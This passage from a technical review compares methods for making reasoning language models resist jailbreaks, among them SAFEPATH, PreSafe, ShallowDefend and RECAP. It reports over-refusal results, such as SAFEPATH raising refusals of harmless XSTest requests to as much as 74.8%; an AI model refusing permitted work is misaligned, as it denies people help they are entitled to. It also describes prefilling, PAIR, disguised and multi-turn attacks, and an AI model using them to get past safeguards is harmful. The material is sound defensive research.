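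SAFEPATH's phrase raises the subject of safety without giving a verdict. Jeung and colleagues also trained the Llama model on two openings that do give one, "I think it's a harmful request" and "I can't answer this question for safety reasons". Training on these openings reduced harmful answers on BeaverTails to 2.7% and 2.0%, respectively, compared with 7.7% for SAFEPATH. But accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, fell from 90.4% to 47.6% and 75.8%. In a published example, both of these models refused to do a currency conversion. The SAFEPATH model also began with its safety phrase, but it solved the problem. A false alarm therefore interferes much less with harmless tasks when the opening is a reminder than when it is a verdict.

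SAFEPATH also lowered some reasoning scores. The Llama model's accuracy on MATH500 fell to 84.0%, and the Qwen model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 54.6% to 51.0%. Other reasoning scores held steady or changed by a few points in either direction. Yang and colleagues measured larger losses in the Llama model. In their tests, its accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 40.0% to 23.3%, whereas Jeung and colleagues had found a drop from 53.3% to 50.0%.

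### When someone else writes the opening

In the prefilling test, Jeung and colleagues started the trace with "Okay, let's provide clear instructions to assist the user," where the trained phrase would otherwise go. SAFEPATH lowered the rate of harmful answers by 29% in the Qwen model and 52% in the Llama model. These are the smallest relative reductions in the table for each model, and most of the others are above 70%.

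The prefilling requests came from BeaverTails, so the results can be set beside those for BeaverTails requests without a supplied opening:

| Model | Own opening | Supplied opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, original | 41.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen 7B, SAFEPATH | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Llama 8B, original | 36.2% | 18.1% |
| Llama 8B, SAFEPATH | 7.7% | 8.6% |

The sentence failed as an attack on the original models, which gave fewer harmful answers with it than without it, but the trained models gave more harmful answers with it. SAFEPATH's advantage shrank from 28.7 percentage points to 7.6 in the Qwen model, and from 28.5 to 9.5 in the Llama model. If the same judge scored both tests, as this comparison assumes, most of the benefit depended on the model writing its own opening, which is what one would expect if training had tied the safety check to one position.

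The trained Llama model still gave harmful answers less than 9% of the time, so losing its opening didn't make it unsafe. But the supplied sentence was short and contained nothing harmful, and the model could still have thought about safety in its second sentence.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, tested SAFEPATH with their own prefilled traces on two other distilled models. In an 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3, the share of unsafe answers rose from 12.1% to 18.5% after SAFEPATH training, and the share of traces in which the model recognized the harm and acted on it fell from 53.4% to 27.2%. In a 14-billion-parameter model, unsafe answers fell from 46.3% to 38.3%. On ordinary harmful requests from a different collection, that model's unsafe answers fell much more, from 36.0% to 15.8%. Zhou and colleagues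 used 2,000 training requests, far more than Jeung and colleagues, so this isn't an exact replication, but the results also suggest that SAFEPATH protects less reliably when the attacker controls the opening of the trace.

### The phrase that comes back

SAFEPATH also seems to have changed more than the opening of the trace. Jeung and colleagues found that the trained Llama model wrote the safety phrase 0.22 times per sample on MATH500, 1.71 times on StrongReject, and more than 8 times under the PAIR attack. No training example had the phrase in the middle of a trace, so teaching the model to write it at the start probably made it more likely elsewhere too.

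Jeung and colleagues interpret the repetition as the model checking itself when its reasoning drifts toward harm. In one of their examples, a user asks for an essay that subtly justifies racial discrimination, and the model repeats the phrase several times before its reasoning becomes unsafe. A model that stops on its own to consider safety partway through a trace has at least one of the abilities it needs to recover.

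But PAIR still succeeded 26.3% of the time, so frequent returns to the phrase didn't reliably prevent harm. Language models also tend to repeat phrases already in their context, whether or not the repetition has any effect. PAIR makes up to three rounds of changes to each request, so the count per trace would be lower if a "sample" includes several attempts. An experimenter could test whether the phrase helps by cutting traces just before and just after it and comparing the answers, as Ri and colleagues did with changes of stance. The most relevant count would come from the prefilling test, where a later return to the phrase could replace the lost opening, but Jeung and colleagues didn't report that count.

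### Needless refusals and hidden aims

Jeung and colleagues did not test SAFEPATH on an over-refusal benchmark, but Yang and colleagues tested it on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. The over-refusal rate rose from 5.2% to 74.8% in the distilled Llama model, from 13.2% to 54.8% in the distilled Qwen model, and from 1.6% to 9.2% in Qwen3-8B. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a similar increase for the distilled Qwen model, from 1.6% to 41.2%.

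These increases make the distilled models' large safety gains less impressive, since some of the improvement may come from a general tendency to refuse. The increases may be due to the training data, which included no harmless requests for the Qwen model and only math problems as harmless requests for the Llama model. Neither model was trained on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The same source tested requests whose harmful aim emerges only when the model combines fragments from a long text. The SAFEPATH model was always safe when it only had to retrieve the aim, but 18% of its responses were unsafe when it had to infer the aim. A model can't judge such a request correctly at the first token of its trace unless it has already combined the fragments while reading. Otherwise, it has to judge the request later in its reasoning or revise its early judgment.

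Training on more requests may not be enough to fix SAFEPATH's remaining safety failures. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on its own complete refusal traces. When both methods were trained on the same larger set of requests, SAFEPATH still averaged 11.5% harmful answers, compared with 4.5% for ThinkSafe.

Yang and colleagues' method, SafeToken, trains even less than SAFEPATH does. It leaves all the model's weights unchanged and learns only the numerical input for one artificial token, which is 4,096 numbers in the distilled Llama model. The token is inserted between the request and the trace. Harmful answers on StrongReject fell from 37.3% to 2.2%, while over-refusal rose to only 11.6%. When the researchers trained a token the same way but put it before the request, the rate of harmful answers was 41.9%, so the token's position mattered a great deal.

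SafeToken was less effective against disguised requests, and the model gave harmful answers to 23.2% of those in WildJailbreak. Yang and colleagues suggest that disguises work earlier, by preventing the model from recognizing the harm. A signal at the start of the trace can prompt a model to act on harm it has recognized, but may not help much when the model hasn't recognized any.

### Deciding before the trace

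PreSafe tries to improve the recognition itself. Chen and colleagues began by comparing distilled models with thinking on and off. Three models complied with 32% to 71% of StrongReject requests with thinking on, and 0.5% to 3.6% with it off. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 67% to 80% with thinking on and 15% to 27% with it off. Turning thinking off permanently would be a poor solution, since it cut the Qwen 7B model's AIME accuracy from 50.0% to 19.3%.

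They also limited the length of the trace. Compliance with StrongReject requests fell fairly steadily as the limit shrank from 1,024 tokens to a handful. Compliance with WildJailbreak requests stayed high even at 32 tokens and dropped sharply only when the trace was nearly gone. For these disguised requests, a sentence or two of reasoning apparently undid most of the safety the models had without reasoning.

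PreSafe trains a reasoning model using safety judgments from models that answer without thinking first. In the main experiments, these teachers were the distilled Qwen 7B model with thinking off and a larger chat model, DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues recorded whether the teachers refused each of several thousand requests, then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict these refusals from the request alone. BERT gives each request $x_j$ a refusal probability $p'_j$, and can label new requests with much less compute than the teachers.

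The next step is to make the reasoning model agree with the classifier. The model reads the request, and its final-layer activations, averaged over the request's tokens, go into a temporary linear head that produces its own refusal probability $p_j$. The penalty for disagreement over $M$ requests is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[p'_j\log p_j + (1-p'_j)\log(1-p_j)\Big]$$

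If the classifier gives a request a 95% chance of refusal and the head gives it 30%, the penalty is about 1.16. It falls to about 0.20 when the head also gives 95%.

The head resembles a linear probe, except that training it also adjusts the model's weights, so that the model's activations separate requests it should refuse from requests it should answer. *SafeKey* (2025) describes a related head that acts slightly later, after the model has restated the request and before the sentence that tends to show whether it will proceed safely.

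A signal in the activations doesn't by itself make a model refuse, so the full loss also includes ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PreSafe}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

In the fine-tuning examples, which determine $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$, harmless requests are followed by a reasoning trace and an answer, and harmful requests by an immediate refusal with no trace. Chen and colleagues discard the classifier and the head after training, so running the model takes no more compute than usual.

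The experiments tested PreSafe on six models. The table shows compliance with the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject and refusals of 500 harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

| Model | Harmful, before | After | Harmless refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.0% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.9% | 7.1% | 4.4% | 7.0% |
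| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.6% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.0% | 2.9% | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.4% | 4.5% | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 67.0% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |

On WildJailbreak, compliance fell from 51.2–64.4% to 14.0–24.8%. PAIR attacks succeeded at most 3.7% of the time. Training mostly preserved reasoning scores. The distilled Qwen 7B model fell from 50.0% to 46.0% on AIME but gained about four points on GPQA.

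The temporary head matters most for disguised requests. When Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero in the Qwen 7B model, so that it trained only on examples of direct refusals and normal answers, compliance was 11.2% on StrongReject and 53.6% on WildJailbreak. With the head, these rates fell to 5.4% and 18.8%. Fine-tuning alone produced most of the gain on plain requests but only a small part of the gain on disguised ones. This is good evidence that training the model's reading of a request can improve its judgment, and that PreSafe does more than teach a refusal phrase.

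The over-refusal results are less reassuring than they look. Alpaca's requests are ordinary, so refusing 7% to 14% of them is a lot, although some of the original models refused just as many. Chen and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that look dangerous, which an early judgment is most likely to get wrong.

They didn't test prefilling or later fine-tuning either. All their attacks change the request and leave the model to write its own output. PreSafe's training examples contain no harmful traces from which the model could learn to recover, and the refusals they publish open with the same sentence, "I cannot comply with this request." In this respect, a PreSafe model resembles the chat models that Qi and colleagues studied. It might still do better after a forced opening, because its activations carry a stronger safety signal, but the training doesn't teach it to use that signal once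 a trace has begun.

Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often unlikely tokens are picked, and found that compliance on WildJailbreak rose markedly above 0.8. This suggests that the refusal isn't completely secure even without a forced opening. Qi and colleagues exploited the same kind of weakness by sampling many replies from a chat model until one had an unsafe opening.

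### An assessment and a stated decision

ShallowDefend addresses conversations in which the user spreads a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks innocent. Before every reply, the model writes a line about the user's underlying intent and then a line with its decision, COMPLY or REFUSE. One version also allows SAFE-REDIRECT, which steers the user toward something harmless.

Ma and colleagues used ShallowDefend to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, and Qwen3-8B, which is. Qwen3-8B writes its usual reasoning trace first, then gives the assessment early in its reply. ShallowDefend therefore lets the model reason before it judges safety, whereas SAFEPATH and PreSafe try to intervene before that reasoning.

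In the simplest version of the training, a program rather than a judge checks whether the model's final decision is right. This is possible because each practice conversation was built from a request already known to be harmful or harmless. The reward is 1 if the decision is right and the model also writes a reply, and 0 otherwise. The model writes 16 outputs for each conversation and learns from the differences in reward among them. If all 16 state the same decision, the model learns nothing from that conversation. This is the same shortage of informative mistakes as in the toy model.

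| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, original model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| Safe replies, new format without training | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| Safe replies, after training | 90.4% | 93.4% |
| XSTest over-refusal, original model | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| XSTest over-refusal, after training | 20.4% | 26.4% |

The safety figures are averages over five sets of multi-turn attacks, which obscures a large difference between automated attacks and those written by people. The trained Llama model was safe in 58.5% of the human-written conversations and in more than 96% of the conversations in each of the other four sets.

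Ma and colleagues then removed parts of the format, this time with a classifier providing the reward. Without the decision line, safety fell in every set, and on the human-written attacks it dropped below the original model's. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less but increased needless refusals. Thinking about the user's intent seems to have made the decision more accurate, while stating a decision was mainly what kept the reply safe. In another variant, they applied the training signal only to the tokens up to the decision. This still made the whole output safer, because the model writes its reply to fit the decision.

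### Whether the weak point has gone

Ma and colleagues argue that ShallowDefend keeps the advantages of early intervention while "removing the single-point attack surface" of shallow alignment. They base this partly on their KL curve, which peaks near the usual position of the decision rather than at the first few tokens, and then fades.

The curve is hard to interpret because of how the researchers measured it. They scored every model on a reply that the original model had written, which contains no assessment or decision. The marked position of the decision comes from the models' own outputs and shows only how many tokens into the output the decision usually appears. The later fall in the curve therefore doesn't show how the models behave after stating a decision. The researchers also turned off Qwen3-8B's reasoning trace during the measurement, although they had left it on during training.

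In a more informative experiment, they replaced the model's assessment and decision with their own text on 104 held-out conversations and let the model write the reply. A forced REFUSE made even the untrained models completely safe, just as a few words of refusal did for Qi and colleagues' base models. A forced COMPLY made the untrained models much less safe, while the trained ones stayed far safer. The trained Llama model was almost as safe as when it made its own decision. So the decision strongly affects the reply, but an attacker who overwrites it doesn't necessarily get a harmful reply from a trained model.

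A harder test left REFUSE in place and added the first few tokens of a harmful reply after it. A few tokens removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama model withstood short openings well and weakened gradually as they got longer. The trained Qwen3-8B did only slightly better than its untrained version, and the difference disappeared with longer openings. Ma and colleagues accept that the defense is "shallow by construction" and say that an attacker who can write part of the reply is outside the scope of their work.

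ShallowDefend makes it much harder to get a harmful reply by sampling repeatedly. Across 12 replies per request, sampled under varied settings, the trained models switched to COMPLY at most 0.2% of the time. This protects better against attackers who can only send messages than a refusal that depends on which first token is sampled. For attackers who can prefill the reply, the weak point has moved from the opening to the text just after the decision. The training made the refusal somewhat deeper in Llama, but very little deeper in Qwen3-8B.

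Neither Ma and colleagues nor Jeung and colleagues tested later fine-tuning. It is therefore unknown, for all three methods, how well these early judgments would hold up under the kind of further training that broke Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety alignment in six steps.

### The case for judging early

The designers' best argument is that a trace gives a model many chances to reason its way into complying. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The original model's trace questions the purpose of the request and raises the possibility of fraud, but the model still writes the email. The PreSafe model refuses immediately, which also saves the computation needed to generate a trace.

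Early methods can also be quick to train. Jeung and colleagues trained the Llama model with SAFEPATH in 1.5 minutes. Two alternatives, direct refusal training and SafeChain, which trains on complete safe traces, each took more than seven hours. Nearly all of this difference comes from running 20 updates instead of 10,000, and Jeung and colleagues don't report whether the alternatives needed that many. But SAFEPATH got better safety results with 20 updates than the alternatives did with 10,000.

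These methods can also preserve reasoning ability. Training the distilled Qwen model to refuse directly lowered its AIME accuracy from 46.7% to 26.7%, while SAFEPATH left it unchanged. Changing only a short stretch of text, or only how the model handles harmful requests, is less likely to damage its other abilities. However, these methods tend to cause needless refusals, a problem that Ri and colleagues, whose comparison of defenses is discussed later, found across training-based methods generally.

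### Rewarding early judgment after a bad opening

None of this requires a developer to choose between early judgment and recovery. Zhou and colleagues trained for both with a method called SARA. Half of its training examples start with an unsafe trace that the model didn't write, an approach borrowed from Peng and colleagues' RECAP. For harmful requests, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{trace}}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

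where $R_{\text{trace}}$ and $R_{\text{answer}}$ are safety scores between 0 and 1, and $N$ is the number of sentences in the trace. The number $k$ counts the sentences before the first one that recognizes the harm and acts on it. In a trace of 20 sentences, the factor in brackets is 0.9 if that sentence is the third and 0.05 if it is the last. (It depends on relative position, so a model could also raise it by writing more after the recognition.)

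Zhou and colleagues compared several rewards on the Qwen3-based distilled model. The first two columns show results with prefilled traces, and the last shows results on ordinary harmful requests.

| Training reward | Traces that act on the harm, prefilled | Safe answers, prefilled | Safe answers, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.4% | 87.9% | 79.8% |
| Safe answer only (RECAP) | 57.8% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
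| Early recognition only | 71.6% | 93.3% | 87.4% |
| SARA's full reward | 75.1% | 97.4% | 95.4% |

Rewarding early recognition alone made the traces better but the answers less safe than RECAP's, so recognizing harm early didn't guarantee a safe answer. With the full reward, the model recognized harm more often than with any other reward and gave safe answers nearly as often as with RECAP. It also became more helpful on harmless requests that look dangerous, and its score on the OR-Bench benchmark rose from 67.6 to 91.2. In this model, at least, rewarding early judgment was compatible with learning to recover from a bad opening.

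## Experiments that train reasoning models to correct an unsafe start

SARA's unsafe openings come from RECAP, a training method that Peng and colleagues released in October 2025 and revised in August 2026. RECAP's reward depends only on the final answer, not on how early the model recognizes the harm.

### Two hundred words from a weaker model

Peng and colleagues first tested how well existing models recover from an unsafe start without such training. They had other models continue from the first 200 words of traces by the smallest and least safe model distilled from R1, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The traces were responses to the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject. The researchers then did the same with openings from the safest distilled model, which has 32 billion parameters. The table gives the safety score, the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged safe.

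| Model | Own opening | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

Openings written by the weak model lowered the safety scores of the four distilled models by an average of 36.4% in relative terms, or about 21 percentage points. The largest model's score fell the most. Openings from the 32B model made the smaller distilled models safer but made Qwen3-4B less safe, because Qwen3-4B is safer than the 32B model. In general, a model's score moved toward that of the model that wrote its opening.

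Needless refusals followed the same pattern. On XSTest, openings from the 32B model raised Qwen3-4B's rate of helpful answers from 84.0% to 93.2%, and openings from Qwen3-4B lowered the 32B model's rate from 97.2% to 88.0%.

### Recovery on math problems

Evidence from outside safety suggests that reasoning models can recover from some other kinds of mistakes in a trace, so these results may not reflect a general weakness. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, collected 600 math problems that all nine of their models could solve. They cut each model's correct trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and altered it there. Some changes added a wrong step or a made-up fact, and others replaced a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of a trace about something else. The model then continued each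 altered trace eight times.

In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for nearly all the problems. Results on science and logic problems were similar. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often.

Recovery seems to depend partly on expressions of doubt, such as "Wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt. The share rose sharply right after most kinds of tampering and returned to normal within about five sentences. It fell to about 7% when von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the trace so far to sound more confident while keeping its content. This seemingly harmless change lowered accuracy more consistently than any other. Adding "Wait" after the altered passage helped most when that passage came from an unrelated trace. On logic problems where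 the trace was altered 10% of the way through, adding "Wait" raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points after an unrelated passage, but by only about one point after a wrong step.

Several distilled models that appear in both studies usually recover from a wrong step in a math problem, but often follow an unsafe opening to a harmful answer. The comparison is uneven because von Recum and colleagues mostly changed one step of a model's own trace, while Peng and colleagues supplied a whole opening from another model. In a closer comparison by Peng and colleagues, openings from the 1.5B model lowered the same four models' accuracy on MATH500 by 1 to 7 points, whereas their safety scores had fallen by 13 to 37 points. But the 1.5B model solves 78% of those math problems, so most of its openings were probably sound.

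The models seem to recover less well from unsafe starts than from errors in math, though the size of the gap is uncertain. A plausible reason is that a wrong step in math tends to lead to a contradiction the model can detect, whereas a harmful plan can be internally consistent from start to finish.

### How RECAP trains

RECAP uses two kinds of bad opening. For harmful requests, Peng and colleagues sampled five traces per request from the distilled Qwen 7B model, which has weak safety training, and kept one that a safety classifier labeled unsafe. For harmless requests that look dangerous, they fine-tuned the same model until it refused far too often, then used its overcautious traces. For example, when a user asks how to kill (stop) a running Python process, the supplied trace begins with the conclusion that the question is unsafe to answer.

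The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones of this kind, and 3,000 math problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests came with a bad opening of up to 500 words, and the math problems never did. For each prompt the model wrote 16 outputs, and other models scored the final answers for safety or helpfulness. The training algorithm, DAPO, compares each output's reward $R_i$ with those of the other 15:

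$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}$$

Suppose that two of the 16 outputs turn back from an unsafe opening and earn a reward of 1, while the other 14 earn 0. The two get an $\hat A$ of about 2.6 and the rest about −0.4. Training then makes the tokens of the two successful outputs more likely by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i (|o_i|-t_0+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\;\sum_{t=t_0}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,\hat A_i\Big)\right]$$

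Here $|o_i|$ is the length of output $i$, and $r_{i,t}$ is token $t$'s probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the outputs. Clipping this ratio keeps any one update small. The sum starts at $t_0$, the position of the first token after the supplied opening, so the model is never rewarded or penalized for words it didn't write.

RECAP reinforces the model's own successful corrections, whereas the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues supply the correction. This has the advantage of being on-policy, but it only works if the model already recovers sometimes, because DAPO discards a prompt when all 16 outputs fail. The distilled Llama model was suitable because it gave safe answers 45% of the time after the weak model's openings.

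### Results with and without a supplied opening

The control was ordinary DAPO training with the same prompts and rewards but no supplied openings. The table gives the percentage of safe answers, except in the last two rows, which give the percentage of helpful answers to harmless requests. Fortress is a set of 500 expert-written adversarial requests, with a harmless counterpart.

| Test | Llama 8B, original | DAPO | RECAP | Qwen 14B, original | DAPO | RECAP |
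|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 | 68.69 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| StrongReject, prefilled trace | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 49.20 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 | 34.40 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| Fortress | 60.83 | 68.86 | 86.84 | 57.91 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
| XSTest, helpful | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.00 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
| Fortress, harmless requests, helpful | 90.00 | 82.80 | 91.80 | 95.00 | 95.00 | 97.60 |

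Ordinary training made both models refuse almost every plainly harmful request, but about a fifth of their answers were unsafe after an unsafe opening. With RECAP, that share fell to between 1% and 2%.

The prefilled openings in this test came from a different model than those in training, but they were the same kind of attack. The gains on WildJailbreak and Fortress are better evidence of a general change, because there the model wrote its entire trace. RECAP also helped against attacks that disguise requests as code, where the Llama model's safety score was between 52% and 63% with DAPO and between 79% and 85% with RECAP.

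Ordinary training made the Llama model noticeably less helpful on harmless requests, but RECAP did not. The Qwen model did not become less helpful with ordinary training, and its XSTest score was the same with both methods. Math accuracy with RECAP was at least as high as with ordinary training. Three human annotators scored 250 of the answers and rated 82.0% safe with DAPO and 92.8% safe with RECAP, close to GPT-4o's figures.

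### How many openings should be bad?

Training a model to recover from unsafe openings could leave fewer examples for training its early judgment, because the model doesn't practice writing its own opening when a developer supplies one. Peng and colleagues tested this by varying the share of harmful requests that came with an unsafe opening. They used the distilled Llama model and left out the math problems and the overcautious openings.

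| Share with an unsafe opening | StrongReject | StrongReject, prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (DAPO) | 99.04 | 87.54 | 69.15 | 71.32 | 90.40 |
| 25% | 99.36 | 95.21 | 67.15 | 71.92 | 96.00 |
| 50% | 98.72 | 96.46 | 79.25 | 80.40 | 92.00 |
| 75% | 99.04 | 96.81 | 85.79 | 85.18 | 91.16 |
| 100% | 98.72 | 97.44 | 80.40 | 82.66 | 89.80 |

Safety against disguised requests was highest when 75% of training prompts came with a flawed opening, and lower when all of them did. Peng and colleagues explain that a model that always receives a flawed opening doesn't learn to begin safe reasoning on its own. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that training a model to recover can make it worse at starting safely.

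The drawback was small, though. Even at 100%, when the model never practiced its own opening on a harmful request, it beat ordinary training by about 11 points on both WildJailbreak and Fortress. It also gave safe answers to nearly 99% of plain StrongReject requests. Scores for final answers don't show whether the model had learned to start well anyway or often started badly and then corrected itself.

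The toy model from earlier can roughly separate them. Harm is $m(1-r)$ on ordinary requests and $1-r$ after a forced opening, so dividing the first by the second gives $m$, the chance of a wrong opening. The DAPO model failed on 3 of the 313 ordinary requests and 39 of the prefilled ones, so its $m$ is about 8%. The model trained only on unsafe openings failed on 4 and 8, so its $m$ is 50%. This fits Peng and colleagues' explanation. But one more or one fewer failure would change the estimate a good deal, and a model may not correct its own openings as often as someone else's. Reading the first sentences of the traces would test this directly, as would cutting the traces there and sampling continuations, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did.

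The main experiments used bad openings 50% of the time, which Peng and colleagues chose as the best balance between safety and helpfulness. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples have the same split. The table suggests that a model needs some practice with its own openings, but that any share of bad openings from half to three quarters works well.

A similar tension appeared during training. On WildJailbreak, where the model writes its own trace, ordinary training led RECAP at first, but its gains slowed while RECAP's continued, and RECAP finished well ahead. Practice with bad openings apparently delayed learning on ordinary requests without limiting how much the model eventually learned. This also fits the toy model, in which ordinary training runs out of mistakes to learn from.

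Lengthening the openings from 100 to 500 words raised prefilled safety from 93.0% to 98.4%. At 700 words, prefilled safety fell to 97.1%, and helpfulness on XSTest fell from 91.2% to 86.8%.

Peng and colleagues also compared unsafe openings with safe ones, on a different set of harmful requests:

| Supplied opening | StrongReject | StrongReject, prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
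| Unsafe | 98.05 | 96.81 | 89.50 | 84.72 |
| None | 97.44 | 82.42 | 63.40 | 70.87 |
| Safe | 71.88 | 57.83 | 33.85 | 65.87 |

Training with safe openings worked much worse than training with no openings. A model that continues from a safe opening usually gives a safe answer, so its 16 outputs earn similar rewards and it learns little from comparing them.

The RECAP experiment shows that giving a model safe openings during training doesn't teach it to produce them. RECAP's objective skips the supplied words, so the model never learns to write them. SAFEPATH also relies on a safe opening, but it trains only those opening words, so the experiment provides little evidence about SAFEPATH or other methods that train the opening itself.

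### Where the model turns back

A model could do well on these tests by learning to change course where a supplied opening ends. Peng and colleagues therefore looked for the first sentence in which the RECAP model reconsidered its reasoning after a bad opening. This sentence came in the first quarter of the model's own text in 31% of cases, the second in 32%, the third in 25% and the last in 12%. On WildJailbreak, with no supplied opening, the RECAP model reconsidered in 74.2% of its traces and the DAPO model in 43.9%.

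One published example shows why a late correction can be necessary. The user asks for 3D-printing designs and spells out the name of a gun part in circled letters. The RECAP model decodes the letters, and only then considers that sharing such designs could be illegal. The DAPO model also decodes the name but goes on looking for designs. A safety judgment at the first token would have come before either model had decoded the request.

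These counts don't show that reconsidering caused the safe answers. Ri and colleagues found that most visible changes of stance had no effect on the outcome, at least in models without this training. Repeating their test on a RECAP model would show whether the same is true after the training.

Two further attacks made it harder for the model to recover. In one, the attacker wrote the entire trace and closed it, so the model had to answer immediately. The Llama model's safety score was 70.3% with DAPO and 98.1% with RECAP, and the Qwen model's was 73.5% and 96.5%. Training on bad openings therefore taught these models to contradict even a completed trace in their answers. In the other attack, the attacker let the model recover, told it to ignore the discussion so far, and inserted the bad opening again. After three rounds, RECAP's score was still 97.4%, compared with 69.7% for DAPO.

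In both attacks, the model still wrote the first words of its answer. An attack that also supplies those words, as in the last row of the table of imagined models, would be a harder test. Peng and colleagues didn't try this or test whether the recovery persists after further fine-tuning.

### Examples that contain the mistake

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach recovery if the examples contain a mistake and its correction. In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such examples because they think models trained only on flawless safety reasoning never learn how to recover from a mistake.

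Zhu and colleagues first looked at how reasoning traces go wrong in the distilled Qwen 7B model and in a version fine-tuned on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of safe reasoning. GPT-4o rated each step of a trace from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). In traces that started safely but led to a harmful answer, the average rating rose from below 1.5 to above 4. They call this a snowball effect, in which a small deviation keeps growing.

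The rise was guaranteed because the researchers had selected traces that started safely and ended badly. Individual traces also may not have worsened gradually, since sudden jumps at different points would average out to a smooth curve. But such traces show that a good opening doesn't always lead to a good answer, so a model that judges safety early also needs to catch later mistakes.

A stronger model made the training examples by rewriting existing traces. For 800 examples, it took a trace that refuses a harmful request and inserted a passage that starts to justify helping, then one that rejects the idea. For another 200, it took a helpful trace for a harmless request and inserted an unnecessary worry, then its correction. The inserted mistakes can come anywhere in the trace.

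Zhu and colleagues then tested the models on 150 traces in which a safe line of reasoning had turned toward compliance. The attack success rate on the distilled Qwen 7B model was 74.7% before training, 54.7% after training on STAR-1, and 9.3% after AdvChain. On Qwen3-4B, the corresponding rates were 30.0%, 12.7% and 8.7%. The test traces closely resemble AdvChain's training examples, since a stronger model made both by inserting a harmful turn into safe reasoning, so the results on ordinary jailbreaks are a useful check. On the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, the attack success rate on the Qwen 7B model was 9.0% after AdvChain and 17.3% after STAR-1.

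AdvChain's advantage was larger on over-refusal. The distilled Qwen model originally refused 16.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 18.0% after AdvChain and 42.0% after STAR-1. When Zhu and colleagues varied the mix of 1,000 training examples, more examples of corrected temptations made the model safer and more examples of corrected worries made it more helpful, so neither kind seems to replace the other.

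AdvChain includes the mistake in the training loss, unlike RECAP and the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. The model therefore learns to write harmful turns as well as to correct them, which would raise both $m$ and $r$ in the toy model. Zhu and colleagues judged only the final answers for safety, so their results don't show whether the traces contained more harmful material after training.

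### Rewarding the reasoning itself

Unlike RECAP, which leaves the content of the trace to the model, other methods reward that content directly. They differ in how much of the trace the reward covers.

In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a safety analysis at the start of the trace, which is closer to early judgment than to recovery training. Their distinctive idea is that the length and detail of this analysis should match the difficulty of the request. In their theoretical model, a request is an average of one harmful concept and $k$ harmless ones that disguise it. They prove that the number of safety-related reasoning steps needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to $k$. Intuitively, the harmful concept makes up only $1/(k+1)$ of the request, so the model needs more reasoning to identify it.

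They also found that, on the most complex of three sets of jailbreaks, sentences about safety made up 24.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's trace when it refused and 6.4% when it complied. This fits the theory, but a model that is going to refuse will write more about safety anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra safety reasoning caused the refusal.

RAPO first uses supervised training on examples that put the safety analysis in its own first paragraph. It then uses reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first reward is 1 if the analysis suits the complexity of the request, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it isn't about safety at all. The second is 1 if the final answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

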